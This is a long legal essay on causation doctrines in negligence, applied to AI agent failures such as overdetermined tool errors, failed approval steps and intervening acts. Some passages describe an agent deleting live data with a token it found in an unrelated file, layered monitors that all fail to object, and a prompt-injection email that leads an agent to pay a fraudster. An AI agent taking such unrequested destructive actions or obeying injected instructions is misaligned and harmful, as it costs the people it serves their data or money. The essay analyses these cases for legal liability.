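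The UK Supreme Court considered the same structure in *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021), a test case brought by the financial regulator against eight insurers. Some policies covered a business for losses that followed a case of serious infectious disease within 25 miles of its premises. In March 2020, the government closed businesses nationwide in response to all the known cases of Covid-19. The insurers argued that the government would have done the same even if one 25-mile circle had been free of the disease, and the court agreed that this was probably true. But twenty such circles more or less cover England, and the same argument would apply to each of them, which would imply that no cases anywhere had caused the closures.

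The court rejected the argument using examples from the legal scholar Jane Stapleton. In one, twenty people push a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 would have been enough. In the other, a company's directors vote unanimously to sell a dangerous product when a majority would have been enough. Under the but-for test, none of the twenty caused the bus's destruction and no director's vote caused the product to be sold. The judges called this result absurd. They treated each case of Covid-19 as a separate and equally effective cause of the closures, so one case within the circle was enough for a claim.

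After *Arch*, there is no objection in principle to treating an event as a cause of harm when it was neither necessary nor sufficient for that harm. But *Arch* does not require a court to do so in a negligence claim. The judges were interpreting insurance contracts, and they stressed that fault and responsibility are irrelevant there. They also agreed with the insurers that in the vast majority of cases, in any field of law, one event does not cause another that would have happened anyway.

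### Two waste plants and a river

The nearest equivalent in English negligence law is material contribution to damage. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce added it to its Legal Statement after consulting on the draft. According to Mishcon de Reya, the taskforce believes the Supreme Court has recently endorsed it as a general principle.

*New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) summarises the taskforce's example of two waste plants on one river, one staffed only by humans and the other run by an AI system. Both plants negligently discharge equal amounts of waste, which together take the pollution above a threshold.

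Whether this example needs a special doctrine depends on the quantities. Suppose the fish die once the river receives more than 100 kilograms. If each plant discharges 60, the total is 120, and stopping either discharge would save the fish, so both plants are ordinary but-for causes. The but-for test fails only if each discharge is enough alone, or if there is another source.

| Discharges (threshold 100 kg) | But-for test | NESS test | Material contribution, as the taskforce frames it |
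|---|---|---|---|
| Two plants, 60 kg each | Both are causes | Both are causes | Not needed |
| Two plants, 120 kg each | Neither is a cause | Both are causes | Unclear |
| Three careless plants, 60 kg each | None is a cause | All three are causes | All three are causes |
| Two plants, 60 kg each, and 120 kg from a natural seep | Neither is a cause | Both are causes | Neither is a cause |

With three plants at 60 kilograms each, any two form a sufficient set, and each plant is necessary to the pairs it belongs to. The case has the same structure as the car on the mountain road, and material contribution clearly covers it.

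The case of two plants at 120 kilograms is unclear because lawyers state the doctrine differently. Mishcon de Reya describes it as applying where no contribution was "necessary or sufficient" on its own, which would leave out a plant that could have killed the fish unaided. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) describes wrongdoers who each contribute to harm that would have occurred in any event, which includes such a plant. The wider version is easier to defend because, under the narrower one, a plant could escape liability by discharging more.

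The natural seep case fails a different condition. According to Mandagere, the principle applies only where there are several wrongdoers and the damage would not have occurred without their collective action. Here the seep would have killed the fish even if neither plant had discharged anything.

Having an AI system run one plant does not change these calculations, but it does mean that "wrongdoer" can only refer to a careless person or company behind the system.

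### Two tools and one payment

The same structure can arise inside a single agent's task. Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. Before each payment, the agent asks a business directory and an account-checking service for the supplier's current bank details, and it accepts new details if either service reports a change. A fraudster sends both services a forged notice that one supplier has changed banks. Neither service phones the supplier to check, and both return the fraudster's account number. The agent reads both replies and pays £80,000 into the fraudster's account.

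Write A for the directory's false reply, B for the checking service's, and P for the payment:

P = A or B

Suppose each provider was careless and owed the company a duty to protect it from this kind of loss. If the directory had returned the correct details, the agent would still have paid the fraudster because of B. Fixing only B would not have prevented the payment either. Under the but-for test, therefore, neither provider caused the loss.

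Under the NESS test, A is a necessary part of a sufficient set that contains the directory's reply, the agent's rule, the invoice and a funded bank account. B is a necessary part of a matching set, so both false replies are causes. An American court could reach the same result by analogy with § 27, although that section is about physical harm. If the company sues in England for breach of contract, it can cite *Heskell v Continental Express* (1950), which the Supreme Court discussed in *Arch*. In *Heskell*, Mr Justice Devlin said that a breach can support damages if it is one of two co-operating causes of equal effect.

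An English negligence claim would depend on how closely the two replies worked together. St John's Chambers' *Material contribution* (2025) discusses *Williams v Bermuda Hospitals Board*, in which a hospital's delay allowed a patient's sepsis to continue for longer. On its reading, the key question is whether the causes work together in one continuous process or are separate and independent. The company would emphasise that the agent used both replies in a single decision. The directory would answer that the errors in the two databases were unconnected, and that the agent needed only one of the replies. The company has the better argument if the log shows that the agent relied on the replies agreeing. If the agent had already paid before the second reply arrived, the checking service's mistake had no effect, and the case is one of preemption.

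Software claims also differ from disease claims in what the defendant can prove. Crown Office Chambers' *The material contribution test and indivisible injury* (2023) explains that a party who materially contributed to an indivisible injury can be liable for all of it even if the injury "might still have occurred" without the breach. Nobody can rerun a patient's illness without the breach to check whether it would have. A tool provider may be able to rerun the agent with the tool's reply corrected and show that the payment would still have gone ahead. The court would then have to decide whether the doctrine also covers harm that would certainly have happened without the breach.

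Some cases that look overdetermined have a single but-for cause further back. If both services had copied a wrong entry from one register, correcting the entry would have corrected both replies, so the register's mistake would pass the but-for test. The same applies if both services ran the same model and one defect in it produced both errors. Since many tools share a few underlying models, a claimant should look for a common source before arguing about sufficient sets.

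### When one source is innocent

In an otherwise identical case, the checking service did telephone the supplier, but reached an accomplice who had taken over the number. It also took every other reasonable precaution. Its reply was still false and still enough to cause the harm, but the service was not careless, so the company can sue only the directory.

| Test | Both providers careless | Only the directory careless |
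|---|---|---|
| But-for | Neither is a cause | The directory is not a cause |
| NESS | Both are causes | Both are causes; only the directory can be liable in negligence |
| § 27, by analogy | Both are causes | The directory is still a cause |
| Material contribution, as the taskforce frames it | Probably both are causes | The directory is not a cause |

The directory has a reasonable argument that it should not have to pay when the checking service was innocent. Damages are meant to put the claimant in the position it would have been in without the wrong. When both providers were careless, then without the directory's mistake the company would have had the same loss but a good claim against the checking service. If neither provider has to pay, the company is worse off than if only one had been careless. When the checking service was innocent, the company would have had the same loss and nobody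 to sue, so compensation from the directory would leave it £80,000 better off than if the directory had made no mistake.

The response is that this argument concerns the amount of damages, not who caused the payment. The directory's false reply did lead to the payment. If the argument succeeded, equally careless providers would owe full damages or nothing depending on how careful a stranger had been, which they could not have known when they skipped the check. The *Restatement* accepts this response, and *Anderson* tends to support it. Even under *Kingston* it would probably succeed, since that case's exception was for fires of natural origin, and someone had forged the notice.

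English authority is harder to reconcile with a rule that requires several wrongdoers. Material contribution comes from *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), in which a foundry worker developed a lung disease from two sources of dust. The employer had no practical way to prevent the dust from the pneumatic hammer, but could have extracted the dust from the grinders. The House of Lords held the employer liable, although it was the only wrongdoer and the hammer dust was innocent. One explanation is that the disease gets worse with the dose, so the grinders' dust presumably did some harm of its own. That explanation does not carry over to a payment made after two false replies, because the second reply does not make the payment any larger.

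*Holmes v Poeton Holdings* (2023) weakens that explanation. The claimant had developed Parkinson's disease after years of workplace exposure to a solvent, and the parties agreed that his disease was indivisible, meaning a higher dose would not have made it worse. The Court of Appeal held that material contribution applies to indivisible injuries too, but the employer won because there was not enough evidence that the solvent causes Parkinson's. CMS's *Causation of indivisible diseases* quotes the court's complaint that "apparent inconsistency and imprecision at the highest level" had caused difficulty in this area. More recent decisions are cautious. LexisNexis' *Zgonec-Rozej v Pereira* (2025) describes a Court of Appeal judgment, in a claim over a psychiatric patient's death, as a check on lawyers who use the doctrine in place of the but-for test.

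A claim can fail when the harm might have come from a source that involved no carelessness. In the 2026 High Court case *Shaikh Abdul Rehman & Ors v Secretary of State*, the claimants sued over Covid-19 infections in care homes, where only some of the possible sources of the virus involved carelessness. They argued that careless exposure had contributed to the infections. CMS's *Rehman & Others v Secretary of State for Health and Social Care* reports that they lost because they could not link the infections to particles from a careless source. They had shown that careless exposure contributed to the risk of infection, but the judge would not treat that as a contribution to the harm.

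The payment case is stronger on this point if the log shows that both replies reached the agent before it paid. If the log shows only that the agent had access to both services, the company is in much the same position as the claimants in *Rehman*.

This matters for AI because AI systems will often fail without anyone being legally at fault. Suppose each waste plant discharges 120 kilograms, and the owner of the AI-run plant tested and supervised its system properly. Under the taskforce's wording, the careless owner of the other plant could escape liability because its neighbour's well-supervised AI system happened to fail at the same time. A careless company would have this defence more often when its neighbours took better precautions. That is a strong reason for English courts to drop the condition, at least where the defendant's own contribution was enough to cause the harm.

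### Contributions too small to count

A test that finds causes where the but-for test finds none may find too many. In the earlier example, the river with three plants receives 180 kilograms of waste. If a cottage drain adds one gram, we can show that the drain is a cause by selecting other waste that really entered the river and weighs half a gram less than the 100-kilogram threshold. The total passes the threshold only with the drain's gram, so the gram is a necessary element of a sufficient set. The same reasoning works for any quantity, however small, as long as we may divide the rest of the waste as we like.

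Dividing the waste also solves Halpern's case, in which two companies discharge 100 and 60 kilograms and 80 are enough to kill the fish. The smaller discharge and 30 kilograms of the larger one form a sufficient set, which would not be sufficient without the smaller discharge, so the NESS test counts both companies as causes.

Digital contributions may not divide in this way. Suppose an agent makes a payment when its sources give at least two points of support. A bank's confirmation counts for two points and an email for one, and the agent receives both. The email would be necessary only alongside half of the bank's confirmation, and a confirmation cannot be halved. The email is therefore not a cause unless a court is willing to split the points.

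Section 36 of the *Restatement* deals with the cottage drain. If an actor's negligence made only a trivial contribution to a set of causes under § 27, the harm falls outside the scope of that actor's liability. The section gives no percentage below which a contribution is trivial. It applies only to overdetermined harm, so a contribution that was necessary for the harm is never trivial, however small.

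In a passage that the Supreme Court quoted in *Arch*, Richard Wright imagines a million people who each add a teaspoonful of water to a flood. If no teaspoonful contributed, the flood would have no cause. He concludes that each contributed, and that the law excuses trivial contributors for reasons of responsibility, not causation. The judges disagreed with his view that causation is purely a question of fact. They thought that whether one of very many events counts as a cause depends on why someone is asking.

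The court was also wary of comparing sizes. One insurer had proposed weighing the Covid-19 cases inside the circle against those outside it, and the court asked whether 40%, 30% or some other share would be enough. The policies did not specify a share, and neither does negligence law, but a court that applied § 36 would have to make some comparison of this kind.

A single training example will usually be a trivial contribution under § 36. Suppose that a model learned a dangerous piece of medical advice from 10,000 web pages and would have learned it from any 1,000 of them. Each page is a NESS cause, as part of some set of 1,000, but it is one of 10,000 similar contributions. A website that carelessly published one page should therefore be able to rely on § 36. The model developer should not, because it failed to filter the pages before training, and a proper filter would have removed most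 of them together. If fewer than 1,000 would have remained, that failure is an ordinary but-for cause. A website also cannot rely on § 36 if the model reproduces something it could have learned only from that website's page, such as a false accusation against a named person, because the page was necessary and so its contribution was not trivial.

This example assumes that training, like the river, has a threshold. In practice, an extra page may only make the bad answer slightly more likely, and the claimant would then have to prove that the page made any difference to the answer actually given.

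A safeguard's failure rarely counts as a trivial cause. When layered safeguards all fail, as they did at PocketOS, each failure is a but-for cause and § 36 does not apply. Overdetermination arises when blocking an action requires objections from several safeguards. Suppose that five monitoring programs check an agent's actions, three objections are needed to block one, and all five programs wrongly fail to object. Correcting one program would produce only one objection, so the action would still go through. But any three failures are enough to let the action through, and each program's failure is a necessary member of some of those groups of three. Each failure is therefore a cause, like the vote of each director who approved the dangerous product, and a fifth of the vote is hardly trivial.

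The NESS test can count a missing safeguard as a cause even if the safeguard would have failed. In the payment case, the company could have told its agent to accept new bank details only if both services confirmed them. The fraudster would still have been paid, because both services were wrong. But the directory's reply was enough without the other service's only because the company used a looser rule, so that rule is a necessary part of the sufficient set that includes the reply. The directory could therefore argue that the company was partly to blame. A court that rejected this argument as too clever would have to explain why it accepts the same reasoning against the directory.

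### The ruling that would settle the point

An appeal court could resolve much of this in a case like the payment example. The record would have to show that both false replies reached the agent before it acted, and replays would have to show that either reply alone was enough to cause the payment. This evidence would remove the doubts about proof that complicated *Holmes* and *Rehman*. Ideally, only one provider would have been careless, because a claim against two careless providers could succeed on the narrow ground that neither can escape liability by blaming the other.

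In England, the ruling would have to come from a negligence claim, since *Arch* depends on what insurers had promised. The court would need to decide whether material contribution covers a cause that would have been enough on its own, and whether a defendant has a defence if an innocent cause would also have been enough. A Supreme Court decision would carry the most weight, because the existing confusion comes partly from the highest court's earlier judgments.

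An American ruling would be binding only in the state whose law the court applied. The ruling would be most useful if that state's highest court adopted § 27 for harm done through software, said whether the rule covers financial loss, and applied § 36 to a party that played a small but real part in the result. A jury's finding that one tool was a "substantial factor" would decide who pays in that case but give later courts almost no guidance.

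## When one cause acts before another can

Suppose the agent in the payment example had paid the fraudster as soon as the directory's false reply arrived, a second before the checking service's reply. Only the directory's reply would have caused the payment. This is preemption, in which one cause produces the harm before another that would have produced it can take effect. The directory's operator can still argue that the directory's mistake made no difference, because without it the agent would have paid the fraudster a second later.

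In the classic legal example, a traveller with two enemies sets out across a desert. One enemy poisons the water in his canteen. The other, who knows nothing about the poison, drains the canteen, and the traveller dies of thirst. He would have died of poison if the second enemy had stayed at home, and still of thirst if the first had, so under the but-for test neither enemy killed him. The usual verdict is that the second enemy killed him, because the traveller never swallowed any poison.

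The same problem arises when Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, since Billy's would have broken it if Suzy's had not arrived first. When two fires merge, a court can treat both as causes, but here it needs a test that counts only Suzy's throw.

### The dispute over "sufficient"

A careless use of the NESS test would count both throws as causes, because Billy threw accurately at a bottle within range, and that seems sufficient to break it. Wright answers that the sufficient set must also include a bottle that is still intact when the rock arrives, just as the fire case requires a house that has not already burned down.

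In an example that Halpern adapts from Wright, Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots Pamela dead before the poison can act. Wright says that the poison would be a cause only if Pamela was "alive when the poison took effect". Halpern doubts that the word "sufficient" justifies this extra condition, because the poisoning and the drinking guarantee her death without it. Either the poison kills her or she is already dead when it would act. He also asks where the list of conditions would stop, since some people might be immune to the poison and someone might have given her an antidote. He concludes that the NESS test needs a formal definition of sufficiency, probably one that uses the equations of a causal model.

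Wright published his fullest reply to critics in 2011. Beckers (2020) explains in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* that the reply depends on a distinction between two kinds of sufficiency. Some facts are sufficient only in the sense that we can deduce the result from them. Causal sufficiency requires that every condition in the "if" part of a causal law was actually present, and that the "then" part is the result in question. We can deduce from the poisoned tea that Pamela would end up dead, but the poison had to act through a series of such steps in a living body, and David's shot interrupted the series before it was complete.

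This reply uses causal laws to explain causation, so it won't satisfy a philosopher who wants a definition in non-causal terms. This circularity is less of a problem for a court, which can ask a pathologist how the poison works and how far it got. Causal models also take the basic mechanisms as given.

### What the formal versions change

Beckers turns Wright's reply into equations. Let ST and BT stand for Suzy's and Billy's throws, SH and BH for their rocks hitting the bottle, and BS for the bottle shattering:

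SH = ST

BH = BT and not SH

BS = SH or BH

The test now applies to one equation at a time. A value is a direct cause if it belongs to a set of actual values that is enough to determine the equation's result, and the set would not be enough without it. A cause is anything connected to the harm by a chain of direct causes. Suzy's throw directly caused her rock to hit, and the hit directly caused the shattering. Billy's throw did not cause a hit, so no such chain connects it to the shattering.

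The model has to include the order of events, because the single equation BS = ST or BT doesn't distinguish the two throws. Halpern therefore says that anyone who argues for preemption needs a variable whose value depends on which cause produced the effect, such as the side from which a bullet entered the body. For the payment agent, a log showing which reply it had received when it paid would supply this variable. Audita's check for effects that never arrived serves the same purpose.

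The chain version has its own defect. Suppose the directory is offline, so the agent queries the checking service instead, receives the false details and pays the fraudster. The directory held the same false details, so the agent would have paid the fraudster even if the directory had been online. Yet the outage led to the query, the query led to the false reply, and the reply led to the payment. Each event is a direct cause of the next, so the outage counts as a cause of the payment. Beckers calls the equivalent result absurd in a case of two assassins, where one assassin's failure to shoot counts as a cause of the victim's death because the other then shoots.

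His remedy, the Counterfactual NESS definition, adds a comparison with an alternative. A cause must produce the harm along some path, and there must be an alternative to it that would not have produced the harm along the same path or part of it. If the directory had been online, it would have led to the payment by a shorter part of the same path, so the outage is not a cause. Suzy's throw is still a cause, because if she had not thrown, the bottle would have broken by a different path, through Billy's hit.

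Beckers also uses this definition to criticise Halpern's. Suppose one company leaves a powerful token where an agent could use it, but the agent does nothing. A second agent, which acts only if the first does not, then deletes the data with its own token. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, leaving the unused token is part of a cause of the deletion. Beckers rejects that result in his version of the example, which involves guns, and I expect most judges would agree with him.

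### A harm that was coming anyway

Once a court has decided who caused a harm, it still has to decide what the harm was worth. In *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Electric* (1932), a 14-year-old boy lost his balance on a bridge in New Hampshire, grabbed a power company's wire, and died from the shock. The current plainly killed him, but the state's Supreme Court held that if he would otherwise have fallen to his death, the company owed nothing, except perhaps for his pain from the shock. If he would have survived the fall with serious injuries, the company owed only the value of his life and earning capacity as an injured person.

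Two English cases deal with victims who suffer a second misfortune. In *Baker v Willoughby* (1969), a careless driver injured a man's leg. Before the trial, a robber shot him in the same leg and surgeons had to amputate it. The driver argued that his liability ended with the amputation, but the House of Lords held him liable for the continuing effects of the first injury. The robber was responsible only for making an already damaged leg worse, so ending the driver's liability at the amputation would have left the victim to bear part of a loss that two wrongdoers had caused.

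In *Jobling v Associated Dairies* (1981), a man injured his back through his employer's carelessness, which halved his earning capacity. Before the trial, he developed an unrelated spinal disease that left him unable to work at all. The House of Lords held the employer liable for lost earnings only up to the time the disease disabled him. Courts always allow for the ordinary misfortunes of life when they set damages for future earnings, and in this case the court knew that one had already happened. The judges criticised the reasoning in *Baker* but did not overrule it.

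Suppose a supplier's careless agent corrupts a hotel's booking system. Repairs would take 30 days, and the hotel loses £1,000 a day until they are finished. On day 10, a flood destroys the servers. By analogy with *Jobling*, the supplier owes £10,000. Now suppose the corruption is the same, but another company's careless agent wipes the servers on day 10 instead. *Baker* suggests that the supplier still owes £30,000 and the other company pays only for the additional loss.

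Wright would apply a similar limit to liability generally. *Blaming the Scots for the common law's factual causation follies* (Stevens, 2011) quotes an email in which he argues that tort liability does not arise if the claimant would have suffered the same loss anyway from causes for which nobody is legally responsible. Stevens asks what principle supports this. Wright answers that tort law protects people from being made worse off by a wrong, and such a claimant is no worse off. The limit would not help the man who drained the canteen, because the poison that would otherwise have killed the traveller was another person's wrong.

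### The brakes that nobody pressed

Many AI failures involve omissions, such as a company leaving out a safeguard or a person failing to make a check. Some philosophers, including Michael Moore, deny that an omission can be a cause. Wright (2014), in *Moore on Causation and Responsibility*, replies that omissions are part of every causal chain involving human action, so a theory that excludes them cannot make causation the main basis of legal responsibility.

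Theorists test their views on a case in which a rental company failed to repair a car's brakes, and the inattentive driver never pressed the brake pedal before hitting a pedestrian. Neither repairing the brakes nor pressing the pedal would have prevented the collision on its own, so under the but-for test neither failure caused it.

The example comes from *Saunders System Birmingham Co. v. Adams*, a 1928 Alabama case that scholars long cited as holding that the rental company was not liable because the driver never braked. Wright (2025) corrects this account, including his own earlier versions, in *Rethinking the Saunders braking case*. The court found too little evidence that the brakes were defective, so the case is not authority for clearing both parties.

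Unlike PocketOS, where any one of several safeguards could have stopped the deletion, the car had one safeguard with two necessary parts:

braking = working brakes and a pressed pedal

Either omission is enough to defeat the safeguard, so neither is a but-for cause of the injury.

Wright has given two opposite answers. In 2011, he followed the braking process from the pedal to the wheels and looked for the first stage that failed. The driver never pressed the pedal, so the process never reached the defective brakes, and Wright concluded that only the driver was a cause. He compared the driver to a fielder who catches a ball before a second fielder can. Fischer objects in *Broken Brakes and Dreaming Drivers* that the faulty brakes are more like a brick wall behind the first fielder. If the wall would have protected a window anyway, it is implausible that the catch saved it.

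By 2022, Wright had come to agree with the German legal scholar Ingeborg Puppe that the brakes take priority because they failed first. He now says, "You cannot cause the failure of an already failed causal process." On this view, the rental company is the only cause. Fischer notes that the comparison with the ball does not support this answer either, since nobody would credit the wall with saving the window if the fielder caught the ball first.

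Exchanging the two omissions in Fischer's own model leaves the equations unchanged, so any definition that relies only on the equations must count both as causes or neither. Under the definition that Halpern and Pearl published in 2005, both are causes. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, each is part of a cause, with a degree of responsibility of 1/2. Other scholars doubt that a factual test can settle the matter. Jane Stapleton and David Fischer, a law professor, would rely on policy in cases of overdetermination. Yuval Abrams accepts that overdetermination can be a factual question, but not when it consists of omissions.

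### The approval that nobody read

Suppose a deployer sells an application that asks for approval before some of its agent's actions, but not before deletions. At a firm that uses the application, the operator approves every request within a second, without reading it. The agent deletes a client's files, and the client sues the deployer and the firm. We assume that both were careless and owed the client a duty.

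The deployer will use the log to argue that the operator would have approved the deletion as well. The firm will answer that even a careful operator could not have refused a request that never appeared. If the court accepts both arguments, then under the but-for test neither the deployer nor the firm caused the deletion.

Wright's two methods agree here that the deployer is the only cause, because the confirmation step comes before the reading, both as a stage in the process and in time. Another reason is that the operator received no request about this deletion, and so did not fail to read one. The operator's habit of approving everything is evidence of what would have happened, like the accuracy of Billy's throw.

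The methods disagree if the application does request approval for the deletion but its "reject" button does not work. This case is closer to that of the hired car, because the operator approves the request without reading it and never discovers the fault.

| Analysis | No confirmation step | "Reject" button that does not work |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Clears both | Clears both |
| Wright in 2011: first stage to break down | Clears the firm | Clears the deployer |
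| Puppe, and Wright since 2022: first failure in time | Clears the firm | Clears the firm |
| Halpern, if the model includes the operator's habit | Clears neither | Clears neither |
| Stapleton and David Fischer | Depends on policy | Depends on policy |

The rule about time can produce arbitrary results. If an update broke the button a minute after the operator clicked "approve" but before the deletion ran, the firm would become the only cause, although neither company had behaved any better or worse. Treating both omissions as causes avoids this, and the companies' fault can then be compared when damages are divided.

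### How a court could avoid clearing both

The client's simplest argument is that a careful deployer would have delayed every deletion by 48 hours, as Railway's dashboard did. That safeguard does not require the operator to read anything at the time, so its absence is a but-for cause of the harm if someone would have noticed the deletion within those 48 hours.

A Florida jury's 2025 verdict against Tesla shows the value of this approach. A driver using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, bent down to find a dropped phone and did not see the junction ahead. The jury held both the driver and Tesla liable. Wright agrees with the result and distinguishes two failings in Tesla's design. The failure to make the car stop for an obstruction was a but-for cause. The failure to make the driver watch the road was a but-for cause only if a watching driver would have noticed the danger and braked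 in time.

The design of a warning may also affect whether anyone reads it. Fischer discusses a spray can whose label warns about fumes but not about fire. A painter ignores the label, and the can later explodes in burning rubbish. Most people asked about this case gave priority to the missing warning. Fischer suggests that a conspicuous warning about explosions might have caught the painter's attention. Likewise, an operator who clicks through routine requests might stop at one that requires typing the name of the database. If so, the missing confirmation step is a but-for cause after all. The client could also argue that the application trained the operator to stop reading by asking for approval hundreds of times a day.

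Other facts count against the firm. In Fischer's analysis, a driver who could have steered around the pedestrian is the only cause, because steering does not depend on the brakes. By the same reasoning, an operator who saw the deletion begin and could have revoked the agent's token is the only cause.

If none of these arguments works, the court has to decide whether two careless parties can each escape liability by blaming the other. An American court could extend § 27 of the *Restatement* to omissions, since each omission would have been a but-for cause if the other party had done its part. An English court could apply the wider version of material contribution. The reasoning in *Kingston* would also support the client.

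The legal theorist Andrew Simester holds that one person's failure to prevent a harm cannot relieve another of causal responsibility for it, as Stark (2025) explains in *Omissions, Non-Interventions and Causation*. On this view, the operator's inattention would not excuse the deployer. But Simester bases his view on the idea that direct causation is enough, so it helps the client most if the court focuses on the deletion command the application sent rather than on the missing confirmation step. Stark thinks Simester still needs to explain more fully why the law should treat omissions as causes at all.

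The client's position is weaker if the operator was not careless, for example because it had reasonably relied on the deployer's assurance that routine approvals needed no review. The deployer could then invoke Wright's limit and argue that the client would have lost the files anyway, without any other wrongdoing. The client's best reply is that the deployer's own assurance was the reason nobody was reviewing the approvals.

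## When another person, or the AI itself, acts in between

A defendant may argue that a later act, which lawyers call an intervening act, came between its conduct and the harm and ended its liability. For example, a hacker might take over the agent, a user might ignore a warning, or the agent might take a step that nobody requested. The defendant's carelessness may still be a but-for cause of the harm, so the dispute is about legal causation. Defendants make this argument more often than the one made by the deployer whose application asked for no confirmation, which pointed to something the operator would have failed to do.

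### The free, deliberate and informed act

In *Causation in the Law*, which the NESS test also builds on, Hart and Honoré give the best-known account of when this argument should succeed. They looked for the principles behind how judges and ordinary people talk about causes. In one of their examples, a man throws a lighted cigarette into bracken. Just as the flames are about to die out, another man deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. Most people would say that the second man, not the first, caused the forest fire, although it would not have happened without the cigarette.

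Hart and Honoré argue that a later person's free, deliberate and informed act, intended to bring about the harm, ends the earlier person's responsibility for it. An act that lacks any of these three qualities does not. In *Scott v Shepherd* (1773), Shepherd threw a lighted firework into a crowded market. Two men in turn threw it away from themselves, and it exploded in Scott's face. Shepherd was liable, and one judge reasoned that the two men were not free agents because they had acted to save themselves. A driver who carelessly hits someone already lying injured in the road does not harm that person deliberately. A nurse who injects a drug without knowing that someone has swapped it for poison acts deliberately but is not informed.

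The principle has an exception for people whose job was to guard against the later act. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out to buy wallpaper and left the front door unlocked. A thief walked in and stole jewellery. The thief's act was free, deliberate and informed, but the decorator still had to pay, because people lock doors to keep thieves out.

Many safeguards in AI systems resemble that lock. Companies limit tokens, filter requests and require approvals because someone may later misuse the system. The exception could therefore apply to many of the cases where a company would want to rely on the principle.

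### Harm within the risk

The third *Restatement* focuses on the defendant's conduct rather than the later person's state of mind. Section 29 limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the defendant's conduct wrongful. In the drafters' example, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it on her foot and breaks a toe. Giving her the gun was careless because she might shoot someone. An unloaded gun would have broken her toe just as easily, so the hunter is not liable for that injury.

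Section 34 applies the same limit when a force of nature or another person's independent act also helped to cause the harm. A court would proceed roughly as follows:

1. Identify what was careless about the defendant's conduct.
2. List the kinds of harm that made it careless, including harm that other people might do.
3. Decide whether the harm that happened is one of these kinds.

The decorator would be liable for the theft under this test too, without any need for an exception. He would not be liable if a visitor came in through the unlocked door, tripped on a rug and broke a leg.

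American courts used similar reasoning before the third *Restatement*. In *Tetro v. Town of Stratford* (1983), Connecticut's Supreme Court upheld a town's liability after a car fleeing from the police crashed and injured the plaintiff. The court asked whether the harm "was of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk" (quoted in Abungu, 2026, *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*). The fleeing driver's recklessness did not relieve the town of liability, because a crash is the kind of harm that makes a high-speed chase dangerous.

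### How broadly to describe the risk

Liability can depend on how the court describes the risk. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole in Edinburgh. A boy knocked one into the hole, and the vapour exploded and burned him. Nobody could have predicted the explosion, but the House of Lords held that it was enough that burns from a lamp were foreseeable. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a lid fell into a vat of very hot liquid. Heat changed the lid chemically, and a minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned a worker. The Court of Appeal held that the employer was not liable because it regarded an eruption as a different kind of accident from a splash, although a splash would have burned him too.

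Abungu expects the same dispute over AI agents. In one example, an agent that controls household devices turns on an electric stove while the resident is asleep, and something nearby catches fire. The resident would describe the risk as an agent operating an appliance dangerously, which any developer could foresee, while the developer would describe the particular chain of events, which nobody could foresee.

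The PocketOS deletion allows at least three descriptions.

| Description of the risk | Was it foreseeable? |
|---|---|
| An AI agent causes a loss of data | Yes |
| An agent misuses credentials to do something destructive that nobody requested | Yes |
| An agent fixing a mismatch in a test environment deletes the live volume with a domain token from an unrelated file | Almost certainly not |

Any accident is unprecedented if we describe it in enough detail, so the narrowest description would defeat nearly every claim. The broadest would make a company liable for lost data even when its own failing concerned some other danger. The *Restatement* acknowledges that it cannot offer a rule for choosing the right level of detail.

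The missing precaution gives some guidance on which details matter, though. A company holds destructive requests for approval because a model may send one that nobody wants. That reason applies however the model obtained its token, so a claim about a missing approval step should not depend on how it did. Companies keep tokens out of shared files because anyone who finds one can use it, so in a claim about the token, it matters that the agent found it in such a file but not what the agent was trying to repair.

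Abungu also argues that broad descriptions are fairer. Developers often choose designs that perform better but are harder to interpret and predict, and they should not escape liability because their product was unpredictable. This argument is persuasive if a more predictable design would have worked. It is weaker if nobody knows how to build an equally capable model that is easier to predict, although the developer could still have limited what the model could do.

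Abungu would mainly change the law on duty of care, by having courts accept that autonomous agents may foreseeably injure people through malfunction, misalignment or misuse. On legal causation, Abungu would still have courts examine the facts closely, so that truly outlandish harms remain outside liability. Weil would apply a generous view of foreseeability to legal causation as well. Abungu also cites Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, for the view that a reasonable developer or user need only be able to foresee the category of harm. None of these proposals specifies how broad a category should be, so two courts could still disagree about the same accident.

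### Malicious users and outsiders

Hart and Honoré's principle seems to fit cases where a criminal uses an AI system to hurt someone. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce compares the developer to a knife manufacturer. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains that the manufacturer presumably knows people can misuse knives, but is not generally liable for a stabbing, because the criminal's independent decision is likely to break the chain of causation. The taskforce therefore thinks a developer or deployer is unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse.

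It recognises two exceptions. A company may be liable if its AI was obviously dangerous. Freshfields adds that this assumes the AI lacked suitable safeguards. The company may also be liable if it could and should have prevented the misuse but didn't. Either exception would apply to a general-purpose system only in more extreme circumstances.

Many AI companies can prevent some misuse of their products, unlike a knife manufacturer, who cannot watch a knife after selling it. A company that runs its model on its own servers receives every request, so it can refuse some, look for patterns of abuse and close accounts. If it has already received warnings about a particular user, the comparison with a knife manufacturer is a weak defense. The comparison fits better when a developer has published a model's weights, because the developer then cannot stop a stranger from running a copy.

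A&O Shearman notes that, in the taskforce's analysis, a developer might also be liable for creating a "source of danger". English courts have long applied this idea to things that strangers can set off. In *Haynes v Harwood* (1935), a driver left two horses unattended in a busy street. A boy threw a stone at them, they bolted, and a policeman was injured while stopping them. The horses' owner was liable even though the boy acted deliberately, because mischief of that kind was the reason not to leave the horses unattended.

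Prompt injection is a close modern equivalent. An outsider hides an instruction in a web page or an email, and an agent that reads it may follow it as if it came from the user. Suppose a deployer lets an agent read incoming email and make payments without approval, and the agent follows an instruction in a fraudster's email to send £50,000 abroad. The fraudster acted freely, deliberately and with full information, but such attacks are well known and are a main reason for requiring approval. The payment is therefore among the risks that made it careless to let the agent pay without approval. The deployer should be liable under § 34, provided that it had a duty to protect the victim from financial loss.

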